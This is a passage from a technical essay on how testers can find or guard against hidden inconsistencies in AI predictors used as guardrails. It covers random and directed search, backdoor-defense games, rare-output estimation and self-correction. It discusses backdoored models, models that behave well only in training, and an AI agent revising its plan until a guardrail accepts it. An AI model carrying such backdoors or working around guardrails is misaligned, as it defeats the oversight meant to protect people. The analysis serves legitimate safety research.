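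Their comparison of models before and after chat training is more informative. The training lowered the score in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. A strong, consistent lean can therefore be a side effect of ordinary training. It can also depend on how the tester obtains the probability. Qwen3.8-27B's totals were too low when Li and colleagues read the probability from the model's first word, "yes" or "no", but too high when they asked it to write a number.

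Errors that cluster in consequential answers would be more suspicious, but honest mistakes may cluster there too, because questions about disasters are often unusual and uncertain. Jev's violations, for example, were concentrated where its answers were uncertain.

A tester could control for this with matched questions, such as whether a program will leak patient records and whether a program with exactly the same flaws will leak the cafeteria's menus. If the direct estimate falls below the implied one only for patient records, difficulty is a poor explanation. With 100 questions of each kind and a predictor as noisy as Gemini, the two averages would typically differ by about 0.08 log-odds by chance, so a lean of 0.3 would stand out. But distorting only one of the 100 harm estimates, even by as much as in the hospital example (0.05 instead of 0.2), would move the average by less than 0.02.

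Potash and Li and colleagues didn't vary how much was at stake. Cho and Koshiyama included questions about health, business and everyday life, and the subject area explained only 3.7% of the variation in their scores. They didn't choose the areas based on how much was at stake, so this is only weak evidence about where ordinary errors are most common.

The remaining sign is that contradictions persist when the predictor is given more computation. If a predictor contradicts itself because it hasn't finished working something out, more computation should help, but often it doesn't. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wording that led a model to reason for longer did not make its answers more coherent. However, each model ran at a single effort setting, so this doesn't show what would happen if a tester deliberately gave it far more computation. Paleka and colleagues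 used extra queries to adjust a model's forecasts to obey a chosen law. The forecasts became more consistent on that law, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on others or more accurate.

Persistence would be more revealing on problems small enough to solve completely, such as the imaginary plant that runs for 16 days. A predictor that still ignores the restart after ample computation may have learned a bad habit, such as using average accident rates for long periods, but it doesn't lack computing power. Researchers could test whether such habits can be told apart from distortions that serve an end. They could train some predictors with known distortions and others with ordinary bad habits, then compare the contradictions each kind produces.

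## Do random queries find a buried inconsistency, or must the tester search for it?

Random queries soon find an inconsistency that makes many checks fail. If only one check in a million fails, they will probably miss it, and the tester has to search for it. A search can take far less work than random checking, but only if something in the answers, or in how the predictor computes them, helps locate the flaw.

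### How many random checks are enough?

Suppose that a fraction f of all possible checks fail and the tester picks checks at random. Each one passes with probability 1 − f, so N of them all pass with probability (1 − f)^N, which is close to e^(−fN) when f is small. To see at least one failure with probability 1 − δ, the tester needs about

N = ln(1/δ) / f

checks. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/f checks.

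| Share of checks that fail | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| 1 in 1,023 | 3,060 | 4,710 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

The second row is the 1,024-day chemical plant with one dangerous day. Random checking is a poor choice there because the tester repeats checks it has already made. Going through the list without repeats gives a 95% chance of locating the dangerous day after 972 checks and certainty after 1,023. Random checking is useful when failures are common, because the number of checks needed depends only on f. If one check in ten fails, 30 random checks are enough, whether the full list has a thousand entries or a trillion.

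The formula also shows that a clean result proves little. If N random checks all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 3/N of all the checks would fail. After 10,000 clean checks, that limit is 0.03%, which is 300 failures in a chain with a million checks, and a buried inconsistency can consist of just one. A clean result also barely lowers the chance that a predictor is inconsistent. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has a single failing check among a million. After 10,000 clean random checks, the chance that the tested predictor has this flaw falls from 0.1% to 0.099%.

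### Why a few checks are enough for some properties

Computer scientists have found that a few random checks are enough to test some properties of even enormous objects. This field is called property testing, and its best-known example is a test for linear functions. A function f that turns a string of 20 bits into a single bit is linear if f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y) for every pair of strings, where ⊕ adds bit by bit and 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. There are about a million strings and more than 500 billion pairs. But if f differs from every linear function on at least 10% of the strings, at least 10% of the pairs fail the test, so about 30 random pairs will probably include one that fails. The same number of pairs is enough for strings a thousand bits long.

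Large errors can't go undetected here because each string is used in about a million checks. In the plant example, each answer is used in at most two, so the predictor can distort ten answers and fail only one check.

Passing the linearity test shows only that a function is probably close to linear, so the function may still have a few wrong values. If it is linear except on a single string, only about three pairs in a million fail, and it will almost certainly pass.

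By the same standard, the answers about the plant are very close to coherent. Ten of the 2,047 are wrong, but every check would pass if the tester changed just one answer, the accurate 0.40 for day 700, to 0.9999. A tester who looked for the smallest repair would therefore remove the only sign of danger and keep all ten errors.

Complexity theorists can make errors in a proof easier to find by rewriting it as a probabilistically checkable proof, a long and highly redundant form that spreads a single mistake over a large share of the possible checks. A checker then reads only a few randomly chosen bits. It always accepts a correct proof, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false claim at least half the time. But this method requires a formal proof, which a forecast about a chemical plant doesn't include.

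### Typical queries and rare ones

A failure rate is defined over some distribution of queries and can be very different over another. This limits the accuracy argument for the Scientist AI predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor epistemically cautious if it is rarely more confident than the posterior justifies. For a chosen margin ρ, an answer is overconfident if it is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from that extreme. In the hospital example, the predictor returned 0.05 when the posterior was 0.2. With ρ = 0.15, that answer is overconfident, since 0.05 is below 0.075 and 0.2 is above 0.15.

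Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the predictor's answers approach the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the queries that arise in deployment. Overconfident answers then also become a vanishing share. They point out that this guarantee is "distributional". After any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries, just as a well-established scientific theory may fail under conditions that nobody has tested. They suggest that safety-critical uses may need more conservative margins.

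Rare failures still matter when a system answers many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and responds harmfully to one in a million, which makes about one harmful output a day. People already send language models billions of queries a day. The researchers also gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely response. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

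The queries can also change after testing. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. An attacker who knows of one query that fails can send it every time, which raises the failure rate for that user from one in a million to 100%. An AI agent that revises its plan until the guardrail accepts it could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

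Another difficulty with coherence tests is that the harmful answer and the contradiction often show up in different queries. The plant's managers might ask every week about the full 1,024 days but never about days 699 and 700 together. A tester who samples from real queries could then see the harmful answer hundreds of times without making the check that exposes it.

A bound on the average failure rate guarantees that every check passes only if the bound is smaller than the probability of drawing the least likely check. If 1,023 checks are equally likely, a failure rate below 1 in 1,023 means that none fail. With a trillion equally likely checks, the tester would have to show that the rate is below one in a trillion, which would take about three trillion random checks without a failure.

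### A hiding game

We can treat the problem as a game to work out the highest chance of success the tester can guarantee, wherever the flaw is hidden. One player hides a single flaw in one of N places. The tester may look in k of them and wins by finding the flaw.

If the tester picks k different places at random from N, it finds the flaw with probability k/N wherever the flaw is. If the other player hides the flaw at random, no plan gives the tester a better chance, because each unsuccessful look shows only that the flaw isn't in that place. The value of the game, meaning the best result either player can guarantee, is therefore k/N. With 10,000 looks and a million places, that is a 1% chance of finding the flaw.

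A real predictor may be easier to test than this opponent. If one general habit produced 100 failing checks scattered among the million, 10,000 random looks would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Some looks may also give information about many places at once. If each look showed which half of the remaining places contained the flaw, 20 looks would be enough for a million places. The refereed computations mentioned earlier work this way.

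A good guess about where flaws tend to occur also helps. Suppose that 10,000 of a million days involve a restart or major maintenance, and that the flaw has a 50% chance of being on one of those days. A tester who uses all 10,000 checks on those days will find it half the time. But if the flaw is on an ordinary day, this tester has no chance of finding it, while a random search would have had a 1% chance. It therefore makes sense to use most of the checks on the most likely days and the rest on random days, which would also show whether the guess was any good.

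### Random and directed search compared

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr compared the two approaches in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The team created random positions without pawns and rotated or mirrored the board. Without pawns or castling, this doesn't change the game, so the rating shouldn't change either.

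For the directed search, they used a genetic algorithm instead of choosing positions at random. The algorithm repeatedly varied candidate positions and selected for the largest change in rating. They ran it three times.

| Change in rating | Random search | Directed search, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| More than 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
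| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |
| More than 1 | 0% | 0% in two runs, under 0.01% in the other |

The directed search found fewer mild failures but many more severe ones. In its first run, changes of more than 0.75 were nine times as common as in the random search. It probably succeeded because the failures vary in size. If a position with a moderate failure resembles others with larger ones, a search can move from one to the next. The plant example has no smaller failures to guide a search, because 1,022 checks pass exactly and only one fails, so a genetic algorithm would do no better there than random search.

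In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues used a model's internals to guide the search. The model predicted whether legal cases involved a human rights violation. When the team reworded a randomly chosen fact in a case, the prediction changed only if it had been close to 50%. When they reworded the fact to which the model's final layer gave the most weight, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped.

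Their results also suggest that random search will need more computation to find failures as models improve. Giving Leela eight times as much computation per position reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues added that it was unclear whether even a directed search could find the important inconsistencies efficiently.

### Comparing all the answers at once

Later work on forecasting improved how testers compare answers more than how they search for inconsistent ones. Paleka and colleagues still scored each check separately, with a few questions per check. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) compared all the answers in a fixed set together. They divided a stock's possible next-day price changes into four ranges and asked models for the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges, 14 questions in all. They then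 used a linear program, a standard optimization method, to compute the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee from the full set of answers.

In one case, a model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. A bettor could use that gap to make a guaranteed profit of 1.1 cents per dollar staked. Across the 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents to 20 cents per dollar.

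This method finds any contradiction among the answers it is given, even one that no small group of answers reveals. In the plant example, the tester wouldn't have to choose the right check. The plant's chance of avoiding an accident on all 1,024 days can't be higher than its chance of avoiding one on day 700, given none before, so the answers of 0.90 and 0.40 conflict. But the tester still has to ask about day 700, because the other 2,046 answers are coherent with one another and no method of comparing them could find a problem. Andrews and Sarkar point out that their measure can only stay the same or rise as the tester adds questions.

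The method is also limited by the exponential growth in possible worlds that makes coherence hard to check in general. With four possible price ranges each day, there are more than a trillion possible outcomes over 20 days.

Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a prompt could raise a model's incoherence tenfold, and that questions linking two stocks or several days also raised it. A tester could direct the search toward the kinds of prompts that produce the most contradictions, although many of those contradictions would be ordinary mistakes.

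### Checking an answer when it arrives

The tester may not need to find the flaw in advance if it can recognize a suspicious query when somebody asks it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible. A backdoor is a change that makes a program misbehave on a particular input, called the trigger, while it behaves normally on almost everything else. Their game has four steps:

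1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f, which answers 0 or 1. The function must come from a known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to say which.

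The defender can see the complete function but doesn't know what the normal one looked like.

When computing time is unlimited, whether the defender can win depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs, d, for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. A class with a higher VC dimension has more room for odd exceptions. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

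In their defense, the defender records the function's answers on a random sample of inputs and trains a substitute on them to predict the answer to the input in question. The defender repeats this with many new samples and rejects the function's actual answer if most of the substitutes disagree with it. Each sample is small enough that it will probably contain no input on which f and f* differ, so the substitutes mostly learn the normal behavior.

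Suppose ε is one in a million and d is 100. The proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, and each sample has at most a 20% chance of including a corrupted answer. With enough votes, the defender wins about 99.85% of the time. A thousand votes would require 200 million answers, and the exact method of prediction takes exponential time. A faster method also works for classes that a program can learn efficiently.

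Defending a decision tree can take much less computation. A decision tree asks about one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a particular leaf 20 questions deep. If the tree has 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches any leaf at least that deep is at most 0.1%. A backdoor that affects fewer than one input in a trillion needs a path of at least 20 questions in either the original tree or the altered one, and the original is unlikely to have such a path for a randomly chosen trigger. So the defender can count the questions on the path and reject the answer if there are 20 or more, without testing any other input.

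This defense is a promising template for testing predictors because it uses the way the function reached its answer. If a predictor departs from its usual reasoning in one narrow case, its internal activity might be unusual there. But trained neural networks are much harder to read than decision trees, and Christiano and colleagues say they have few examples of such defenses.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a program can contain hidden behavior that no feasible number of queries would find. Christiano and colleagues also proved, under similar assumptions, that no efficient defender can do much better than guessing if the attacker may use any reasonably small program. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of program used in their proof. Training could more plausibly produce a network that is merely very hard to understand, but a defender who could examine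 the whole training process might still find the trigger.

The attacker in the game must accept a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a flaw that arises in a predictor's training depends on the training data and the network's design. Christiano and colleagues therefore find defenses based on learning unsatisfying, since the process that trains the substitutes resembles the one that produced the flaw. In the plant example, substitutes trained on a sample of the predictor's answers would mostly learn that every day is ordinary. They would accept the predictor's 0.90 for the whole period and reject its accurate 0.40 for day 700. That rejection could still draw attention to the right day, but only if somebody had asked about that day.

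### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Another approach is to estimate how often failures occur without waiting to see one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on three small language models. They chose words or word fragments that a model would produce on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and measured the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs. They then tested methods for estimating those rates from only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, random sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero, which can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

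One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as likely to come up, each success with it counts as only a thousandth of a success. Angell and colleagues used the same idea to estimate how often a model gives harmful responses. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled its responses, and weighted them to match the original model's probabilities. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, so about 500 could detect a probability of around one in 10,000.

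Importance sampling fails if the search never finds an example, so Wu and Hilton also tested methods that don't need one. In the best of these, they recorded the model's internal activity just before its output, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. A sample of 65,536 records yields 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target word. To show why such methods are useful, they give the example of a program that returns a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular code, but anyone can easily estimate the code's probability by treating the codes as random.

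Importance sampling was the more accurate approach in Wu and Hilton's experiments, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that ranking. For the rarest outputs, the searches often found nothing, so the estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted these estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu tested the same models with a method that moves toward the rare output in stages, through the model's internal activity. Nine stages with a one in ten chance each, for example, give a probability of one in a billion. This staged method was usually more accurate than recombining records, which tended to overestimate the rarest events. But recombining did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, as a safety test might.

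Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculated how the distribution of activity changes from one layer of a network to the next, without using any samples. In some cases this was more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. But their networks were untrained, with random connections, and training creates special cases that such calculations may miss.

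None of these studies estimated how often coherence checks fail. A tester could try to estimate this by defining the rare event as a check that fails by a wide margin. Wu and Hilton suggest a similar plan for detecting a model that behaves well only during training. The tester would choose a distribution broad enough to include every input that might arise in deployment, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic response. They add that "catastrophic" would have to be defined strictly enough that a model couldn't produce such a response by accident. For coherence checks, the margin would have to be wide enough to exclude the ordinary mistakes of honest predictors.

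The hardest case would be a single isolated contradiction. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted risks at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested by extrapolating how the highest probabilities rose with the number of queries. One failing check among a million that pass exactly would produce no such trend. Methods that recombine internal activity can err the other way, returning a small positive number even when no check fails. To distinguish one contradiction from none, the tester would need an estimate accurate to about one in a million, and even that estimate would not show where the predictor's answers conflict.

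## Can a tester be safe without finding the flaw?

A tester can sometimes protect itself from a flaw it can't find. If a question has the right mathematical structure, the tester can work out the answer several times from other, randomly chosen questions and take the most common result, which will be correct if errors are rare. Most questions about the world don't seem to have that structure. For those, the tester can distrust long chains of reasoning or reject conflicting answers, but both rules also exclude correct answers.

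### Outvoting an error

In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld presented self-correction, a way to get correct answers from a program that is sometimes wrong. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains it with simple arithmetic functions.

Suppose a program is meant to multiply any whole number from 0 to 99 by 7 and return the last two digits. The right answer for 12 is 84, but the program returns 5. A tester who wants the answer for 12 picks a random number r from 0 to 99 and runs the program on 12 + r and on r, keeping only the last two digits throughout. Since 7 × (12 + r) − 7 × r = 7 × 12, the difference between the two results should be the answer for 12.

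| r | Program's answer for 12 + r | Program's answer for r | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 99 | 15 | 84 |
| 80 | 44 | 60 | 84 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 68 | 5 | 63 |

Only the last two values of r give a wrong result, because only they make the tester ask about 12. The other 98 give 84, so the tester repeats the procedure and takes the most common result. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) writes the method as P(x + r) − P(r), where P is the program.

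It doesn't matter where the errors are. Because r is random, r and 12 + r are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. If the program is wrong on 10% of inputs, both answers are right at least 80% of the time, and the majority of 25 votes is wrong less than once in 2,000 times. For multiplication with remainders, Warmbrand gives a version that splits each product into four random ones and works if the program is wrong on at most 1 input in 16. Reducing the chance of a wrong result to one in a million then takes 166 votes, or 664 questions. In both versions, numbers with more digits need no more votes.

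The tester must first establish that the program is right most of the time. Checking that the answers for two numbers add up to the answer for their sum isn't enough, because a program that always returned 0 would pass. Warmbrand therefore adds a second test, which in this example checks that the answer rises by 7 when the input rises by 1. The always-zero program's answers are consistent with each other, so the tester can reject it only by using this outside fact.

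A tester could try the same idea on the chemical plant, where the predictor ignores the dangerous restart on day 700. The tester assigns each of the 1,024 days to one of two sets by flipping a coin. The tester then asks the predictor for the chance of no accident on the first set of days, and for the chance of no accident on the second set given that there was none on the first. By the chain rule, the product of these two probabilities is the chance of no accident over the whole period.

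If the predictor is wrong only about the ten periods that come from repeated halving, both answers are accurate and their product is 0.36, so the tester gets the right answer without learning which day is dangerous. But this fails if the predictor treats every day as ordinary in any question about more than one day. One of the two sets always contains day 700, so every vote returns 0.90.

### Removing a fault without detecting it

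*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses self-correction against backdoors. In one example, a tax authority buys a model that screens returns for fraud. The supplier has secretly built it to approve a fraudulent return when the address is changed slightly, such as from "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St." A defense might remove the backdoor even if no feasible test could detect it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

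Their simplest defense applies when the correct answer is close to a linear function of n numerical inputs. The defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input in question, each typical of the data. It draws a line through the model's answers at those points, reads off the value at the input, and takes the median over many repetitions. This replaces the subtraction used above, which can fail here because one of the random points may fall outside the range of the data. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning the function from scratch would take at least about n examples.

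This defense makes small errors grow. With 100 inputs, it can guarantee an answer within 1 unit only if nearly all the model's original answers are within 0.0005. An attacker can still choose the result within that 1-unit margin. A similar defense works for polynomials, but it can multiply errors by hundreds of millions with 100 inputs and degree 3.

Another of their defenses covers functions of yes-or-no inputs that are built entirely from strong patterns, including shallow decision trees. A rare fault can't hide or create a strong pattern, so the defender can extract the patterns from the suspect model and measure the strength of each on correctly labeled examples. A tester who asks about events that haven't happened yet has no such examples.

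These guarantees assume nothing about how the model works. They require only that it be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few random examples, and that the true answers have the right structure. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their approach does not help when the true answers have no structure. If a coin flip decided the answer for each input, the answers for other inputs would give no information about the input being tested. They leave open whether suitable structure is common in real-world data.

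### Do questions about the world have this structure?

Mathematicians know of suitable structure mainly in mathematical functions, and for decades experts had to derive each case by hand. In *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024), Erata, Paradise and colleagues automated the search and found formulas for 64 of 80 functions, including the first known one for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve common in neural networks. But all 80 were mathematical functions, such as exponentials, logarithms and sines. It isn't clear what random quantity a tester could add to a question like "Will this program leak patient records?" to get another question that makes sense.

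A tester can use the laws of probability to split a question at random. For any statement B, the chance of a leak equals the chance of a leak with B plus the chance of a leak without B. The tester could choose B at random, for example "it rains in Lisbon on Tuesday". However, both new questions still mention the leak, so a predictor that understates the chance of every leak will understate both answers.

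In the arithmetic example, neither question alone reveals anything about the number 12. Erata and colleagues note that the same property lets a weak device use two powerful ones to compute a function without showing either the input. A predictor with no memory is much like two devices that can't communicate, which would help the tester if it could disguise its questions this well. Nobody has shown how to do that for ordinary questions about the world.

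Outvoting can also discard a correct answer when that answer is a real exception to the pattern. This can't happen in arithmetic, where an answer that doesn't fit the pattern is always a mistake. Goldwasser and colleagues aim for answers that are accurate on average and unaffected by the backdoor, not for the exact truth about every input. A fitted pattern, like the trained substitutes described earlier, could therefore remove the true warning about day 700.

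### Making one error show up in many places

A tester could ask for an argument rewritten as a probabilistically checkable proof, the redundant form mentioned earlier, instead of outvoting errors. *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* describes the problem this solves. A standard translation turns the statement "this claim has a valid proof" into a long list of small conditions on yes-or-no values. Even when the claim is false, it is easy to choose values that satisfy every condition except one, which closely resembles a buried inconsistency.

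After the rewriting, if a claim is false, every choice of values violates at least a fixed share of the conditions, however long the list is, so random checks soon find a violation.

A small code shows how redundancy can do this. Take three bits, a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, and write down every possible sum of them, counting 1 + 1 as 0:

| | a | b | c | a + b | a + c | b + c | a + b + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
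| Original bits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After changing b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Changing one bit changes four of the seven entries. With 20 bits there are more than a million sums, and changing one bit changes just over half of them. The table grows too quickly to be practical for long proofs, but *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* explains that the rewriting can achieve a similar effect with a proof only polynomially longer than the original.

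This requires a formal proof, because the rewriting turns every step of the checking into arithmetic on bits. A forecast about the plant depends on things like an engineer's judgment that the restart is dangerous, and no equation connects that judgment to the rest of the argument. Theorists treat such a judgment as the answer of an oracle, which a program can query but not look inside. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 separate oracle answers and one is misreported. Rewriting the other steps can't spread the error, because nothing else in the argument determines what that answer should have been.

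Chiesa and Liu (2020) proved several impossibility results for probabilistic proofs about computations that consult natural kinds of oracle. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that there are no short proofs for computations that consult an oracle whose answers are random. This holds even if the checker can question the prover, and even if a cheating prover has limited computing power.

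*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) finds two exceptions in which verification becomes possible again. In the first, the conclusion would still hold if a small share of the oracle's answers were wrong, which is close to the stability that prover-estimator debate requires. In the second, the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, one of the structures that allow self-correction. Human judgment probably doesn't follow a polynomial, so a tester would usually have to rely on the first exception. The paper's protocols need only one prover, so they suit a tester with one predictor and no opponent.

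A formal proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises. If one premise is that the plant has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding an accident each day, a valid proof will confirm its 0.90 chance of avoiding one over the whole period, even if the daily figure is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate the rest. A tester could require similar proofs for a predictor's calculations, but would still need another way to test the premises.

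### Treating a long chain as weak

A tester can also refuse to trust a long argument unless its conclusion would still be credible if every step were slightly less certain. The estimator in prover-estimator debate does this.

Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 links and the tester allows a 1% chance that each one is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that every link holds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The result changes a great deal if the errors are related:

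| How the errors are related | Chance that all 100 links hold |
|---|---|
| All the links fail together or none do | 0.99 |
| Each link fails independently | 0.37 |
| Exactly one link always fails | 0 |

In an obfuscated argument, exactly one link fails, so even 0.37 can be too high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have allowed for this case since July 2026, when they corrected an error in their main theorem. They now define stability by each sub-claim's overall probability instead of its probability given other sub-claims. Some conclusions hold up well even under this stricter test. In the earlier example where 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, a 1% doubt about each of the 66 lowers the chance that most of the 99 support it by at most 4 percentage points.

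Suppose the tester adds 0.001 to the estimated chance of an accident at the plant each day. The estimated chance of avoiding an accident then falls from 0.9999 to 0.9989 on an ordinary day, and from 0.90 to 0.32 over the whole period. A tester who needed at least 0.8 for the whole period before letting the plant run would refuse, even without finding the flaw on day 700.

The discount works here because it lowers the logarithm of the answer by about 1.02, which is more than the hidden violation of 0.92 at day 700. Over 16 days, the same daily discount would lower the logarithm by only 0.016, far too little to offset a violation of that size. But a 16-day chain needs only 15 checks, so the tester can do them all. The discount gives the most protection on long chains, which are also the hardest to check.

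However, the discount doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of plant. A plant with no dangerous restart, whose chance really is 0.90, also gets 0.32, so the tester shuts it down too. Prover-estimator debate has the same drawback.

The tester should also count its doubt against the claim that would permit an action, which for a guardrail is the claim that no harm will follow. Suppose harm requires ten steps, each with a probability of 0.8. The chance of harm is 0.107, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1 blocks the action. If the tester subtracts 0.01 from each step's probability because the chain is long, the chance of harm falls to 0.095 and the guardrail allows the action.

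More evidence can justify accepting some of the sound conclusions that this rule rejects. If five independent arguments each have a 0.37 chance of being sound, and any one would be enough, the chance that at least one is sound is about 0.90. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software example, the programmer supplies so many tests that the reviewer can doubt any one of them and still accept the code. Relying on more evidence is reasonable for software or drug trials, where people can collect it, but there may be no independent evidence for a plant that has never run.

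### Refusing to answer when two routes disagree

A simpler rule is to calculate a quantity in two ways and use the answer only if they roughly agree. In the hospital example, the predictor directly estimates the probability of a leak as 0.05, but its answers about the causes imply 0.2. A tester that allows a difference of at most 0.1 blocks the installation without having to decide which estimate is wrong. A less drastic rule uses the higher estimate of harm. It also blocks the installation, but it doesn't stop an action when both estimates are safely low, even if they disagree.

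This lets the tester protect itself by detecting a conflict, without locating its source. But it works only if the second route passes through the place where the answers conflict. For the plant, the direct answer is 0.90 and the two halves also imply 0.90, so the tester would see no conflict and accept the answer.

The rule also rejects sound conclusions when small errors across many links add up. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 links, each with a correct probability of 0.999, and the predictor's direct answer of 0.90 is right. When the tester asks about the links separately, the predictor gives 0.994 for each, which is 0.005 too low. Together, these answers imply a probability of 0.55 for the conclusion, so the tester rejects the correct direct answer. With five links, the same errors would give 0.97 instead of 0.995, and the direct answer would pass.

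If the tester allowed a difference of 0.4, it would accept the long chain, but it would also accept the hospital's difference of 0.05. If it allowed larger differences only for longer chains, it would accept larger differences from a distorted predictor where its errors are already hardest to find.

The tester also refuses more often when it makes more comparisons. Suppose each decision requires 20 independent comparisons, and the tester refuses if any of them shows a gap of more than 0.5 log-odds. At the rates in Potash's tests, it would refuse about 27% of decisions with GPT-6.1 Sol and 99% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rule is therefore practical only if the predictor is already very coherent or the tester makes just a few carefully chosen comparisons.

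Refusing is also not always safe. Suppose a hospital must choose between two drugs, and the tester rules out any drug whose risk estimates conflict. A predictor that gives conflicting estimates only for the better drug would lead the hospital to use the worse one, even if all its estimates for the worse drug were accurate.

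## Can a deeply buried inconsistency still change a decision that matters?

A buried inconsistency can accompany a harmful decision, but only if someone acts on a wrong answer. Most decisions use a handful of the predictor's answers, so a contradiction among the rest does no damage by itself. But an answer people act on can be wrong while the contradiction that would expose the error is among answers nobody reads.

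### Errors that never reach the decision

If the predictor contradicts itself about which of the chemical plant's two canteens will close first, the owners can ignore the contradiction, because it doesn't affect whether the plant is safe to run.

Even errors about relevant facts often make no difference. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011) describes a Bayesian network about a building with a fire alarm. Somebody reports that people are leaving, but there is no smoke, and the network gives a probability of 0.50 that someone has tampered with the alarm. Chan and Darwiche had a program look for single changes that would raise this to at least 0.65. It found that either raising the initial probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 or lowering the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047 would be enough. No change to any one of the numbers for fire, smoke, the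 alarm or people leaving would have worked, however large. Someone who would act only at 0.65 or above could therefore tolerate a gross error in any one of those numbers.

Language models also often reach the right answer despite a wrong step in their written reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a correct chain of reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On grade-school math problems, the small open model Gemma-2-9B-IT ignored the altered step in 94.5% of runs and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.9%.

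von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did something similar to nine models trained to reason at length. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and other disruptions at five points in each chain. The models nearly always recovered, although early disruptions did more damage and recovery could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

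These results are more reassuring about slips than about distortions. Both teams used only problems that the models had already solved, so the models could work out the right step again. A predictor that has learned to ignore the restart on day 700 would make the same mistake every time it recalculated.

### Errors that the answer inherits

An error deep in a chain does reach the decision if the predictor computes its answer from it. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Gemma carried the altered step through to a wrong answer in 40.9% of Jia and Mu's runs. The kind of alteration doesn't explain the difference from the math problems. When they changed only numbers, errors reached the answer 16 times as often in the collection's multistep arithmetic as in grade-school math. A model trained specifically to reason passed on fewer errors. (The 40.9% may be too high, because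 two people who reviewed one group of supposed failures decided that the model had ignored the altered step in 40% of them.)

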